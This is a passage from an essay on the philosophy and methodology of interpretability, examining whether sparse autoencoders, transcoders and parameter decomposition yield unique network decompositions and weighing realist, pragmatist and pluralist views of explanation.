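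Even the same kind of ablation can give different results, depending on how the researcher groups the parts. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 1 and −1 to an output that simply adds them. If they are ablated separately, removing either one changes the output by 1, so both are important. If they are grouped into a single component, scaling it by any factor m leaves its contribution at m(1 − 1) = 0, so the component is unimportant. VPD ablates subcomponents first and groups them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test stricter than it needs to be, and say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

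Activation-only methods involve such choices too. People who use SAEs assume that features are sparse and that the network represents them as directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people who use top-k and JumpReLU SAEs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. So the choices in computation-level criteria are no reason to go back to reconstruction alone.

### What fixing a criterion settles

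The best reply to this objection is that choosing a criterion is different from choosing the result, because the network determines which decompositions meet it. People can also criticise a criterion by working out what it implies in a case they understand. For instance, the toy network with 64 circuits revealed a gap in the importance loss, and VPD's frequency penalty addresses that gap.

For this to work, researchers have to fix the criterion before they see the decompositions. For instance, a researcher who adjusts SPD's importance penalty until the method gives the expected answer for the toy network with 100 features has in effect chosen the result.

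The reply also doesn't help researchers choose between measures of simplicity. The network determines which dictionary is shorter under each way of writing the description, but not which way to use. So anyone who claims that a decomposition is the simplest needs to state the measure. Researchers could also rank the same decompositions under several measures and put more trust in a ranking that stays the same.

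A decomposition that makes false predictions is wrong under any measure of simplicity. For example, the model's closing-bracket prediction collapses without five particular attention subcomponents, so an account in which those five do nothing is wrong, however short it is. Bounded pluralism is therefore easier to defend when it excludes decompositions for being wrong than when it excludes them for being long.

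Méloux and colleagues suggest some ways to make the criteria stricter. One comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. The simple model must account for all the states of the detailed one, and leaving out any component requires a causal justification. VPD's any-combination test similarly checks whether the parts an explanation ignores make a difference. Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework from Vilas and colleagues, borrowed partly from cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers trust an explanation once it has passed several different kinds of test.

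### Different methods, different parts

Another objection is that even if each method left only one candidate, transcoders, Jacobian SAEs and parameter decomposition would still produce three different decompositions. Their parts would also differ in kind, since transcoders replace a layer, Jacobian SAEs describe its inputs and outputs, and parameter decomposition splits its weights.

This makes it hard even to compare how many parts each method uses. For instance, one cross-layer transcoder latent can serve several layers, while VPD needs two sets of subcomponents for a single MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters, none of which is obviously the correct count.

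One reply is that the methods answer different questions, as Farnik and colleagues say of transcoders and Jacobian SAEs. This reply fits the definition given by Méloux and colleagues, who call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, a transcoder and a parameter decomposition are never incompatible, because they simplify the network in different ways.

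But the two can still contradict each other. In the earlier example, everything blue in the training text is square and everything square is blue. A transcoder with a latent that reads "square" predicts that the layer will write v for a red square, while a parameter decomposition with a single component that reads "blue" predicts that it won't. Running the layer on a red square would show which prediction is right. The definition works well for the experiments it was made for, where the method stays fixed, but it doesn't show that different methods can't conflict.

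This suggests the other reply, that researchers can check the methods against each other. They could change an MLP layer's input slightly and compare the change in its output with the change in the transcoder's output, and with the change when only VPD's important subcomponents stay in the layer. The test has to leave out the unimportant ones, because all the subcomponents together are the original network and would always match it. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of Jacobians was in effect the transcoder half of this test, and the Jacobians matched only loosely.

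A test like this can show that a method is wrong about a layer, but it can't show which division into parts is right. For example, the standard and rotated splits of the identity matrix both respond correctly to every change in the input when all their parts are kept. If a transcoder and a VPD decomposition both predicted a layer's responses well, we would have two ways to divide the same computation and no reason yet to reject either.

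Bushnaq and colleagues think parameter decomposition has an advantage here. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can compute functions that the original architecture can't represent. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the computation looks like before they choose a replacement. Any combination of parameter components, however, is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. This rules out some invented computations, but it doesn't ensure that the parts match the mechanism, because the lookup table also consists entirely of valid weights.

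### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

How much the remaining plurality matters depends on what you think an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist view that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. On this view, researchers try to recover the ur-explanation, and their explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it.

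They adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't approximately true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that accurate predictions on new data would be a miracle if the networks hadn't learned something close to the real structure of the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions, they argue that it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

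The first step gives a reason to think that networks contain structure, but not that they contain separable parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean that a short description can reproduce the observations. Their example is a pendulum, whose position at any time follows from one equation and the starting conditions. A sparse decomposition needs parts that each matter only some of the time, and that equation has no such parts. So a network could be as compressible as the pendulum's motion and still have no good sparse decomposition.

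The second step depends on what counts as success. The original argument is about new predictions, but a decomposition that reconstructs activations well has usually been trained to do that. Its success is then no miracle, even if its parts are wrong. The argument is stronger when a decomposition predicts something it wasn't trained on, such as the effect of a new kind of intervention. The transcoders that learned to correct one another's errors did well under the conditions they were trained for and much worse under others.

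Neither step supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. Two different explanations could both succeed, and neither success would be a miracle if both described the same computation in different terms. Their formal definition of faithfulness doesn't secure uniqueness either. It requires the explanation's activations to match the network's at each layer, which is close to what a transcoder's loss measures. The standard and rotated splits of the identity matrix reproduce every activation exactly, so both are perfectly faithful by this definition.

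A realist can still hold that there is one computation and that several descriptions of it are right, at different levels of detail, while others are wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and aims.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Méloux and colleagues, who cite the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein for this view, say a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation if the available ones allow prediction and control. Their example is a dispute in interpretability. Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may work by activating dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues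 think the dispute is resolved once both sides state their aims.

That is true for some aims. If you only want to change the network's answer, a dormant pathway may be enough. But deleting a pathway that the network doesn't normally use wouldn't remove an ability. The more interventions a pragmatist wants to predict, the closer the pragmatic standard comes to the realist one. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that a decomposition should survive the ablations people would actually want to perform.

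Pluralists such as Stephen Kellert and Angela Potochnik, whom Méloux and colleagues also cite, think the world is too complex for one complete explanation, and that several can coexist because they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. This is a good defence of using both transcoders and parameter decomposition. It doesn't explain why five VPD runs that differ only in their random seed give such different parts, since their goal and way of simplifying are the same. Either the differences are harmless, like a choice of axes, or the criteria leave out something that matters.

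The wish for a single explanation may also be partly psychological. Méloux and colleagues mention research on people's need for definite conclusions, and ask whether uniqueness is achievable at all. They give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in terms of different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

Physicists can accept both formulations because they know how to translate between them. The rotated splits of the identity matrix are also easy to translate into one another. For language models, Li rewrote one SAE run's latents in terms of another's, and this partial translation recovered just over half of the other run's attribution graph. A translation that recovered nearly everything would suggest that the runs describe the same computation in different terms. If no translation can recover some part of the graph,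 the two runs may give conflicting descriptions of the network itself there.
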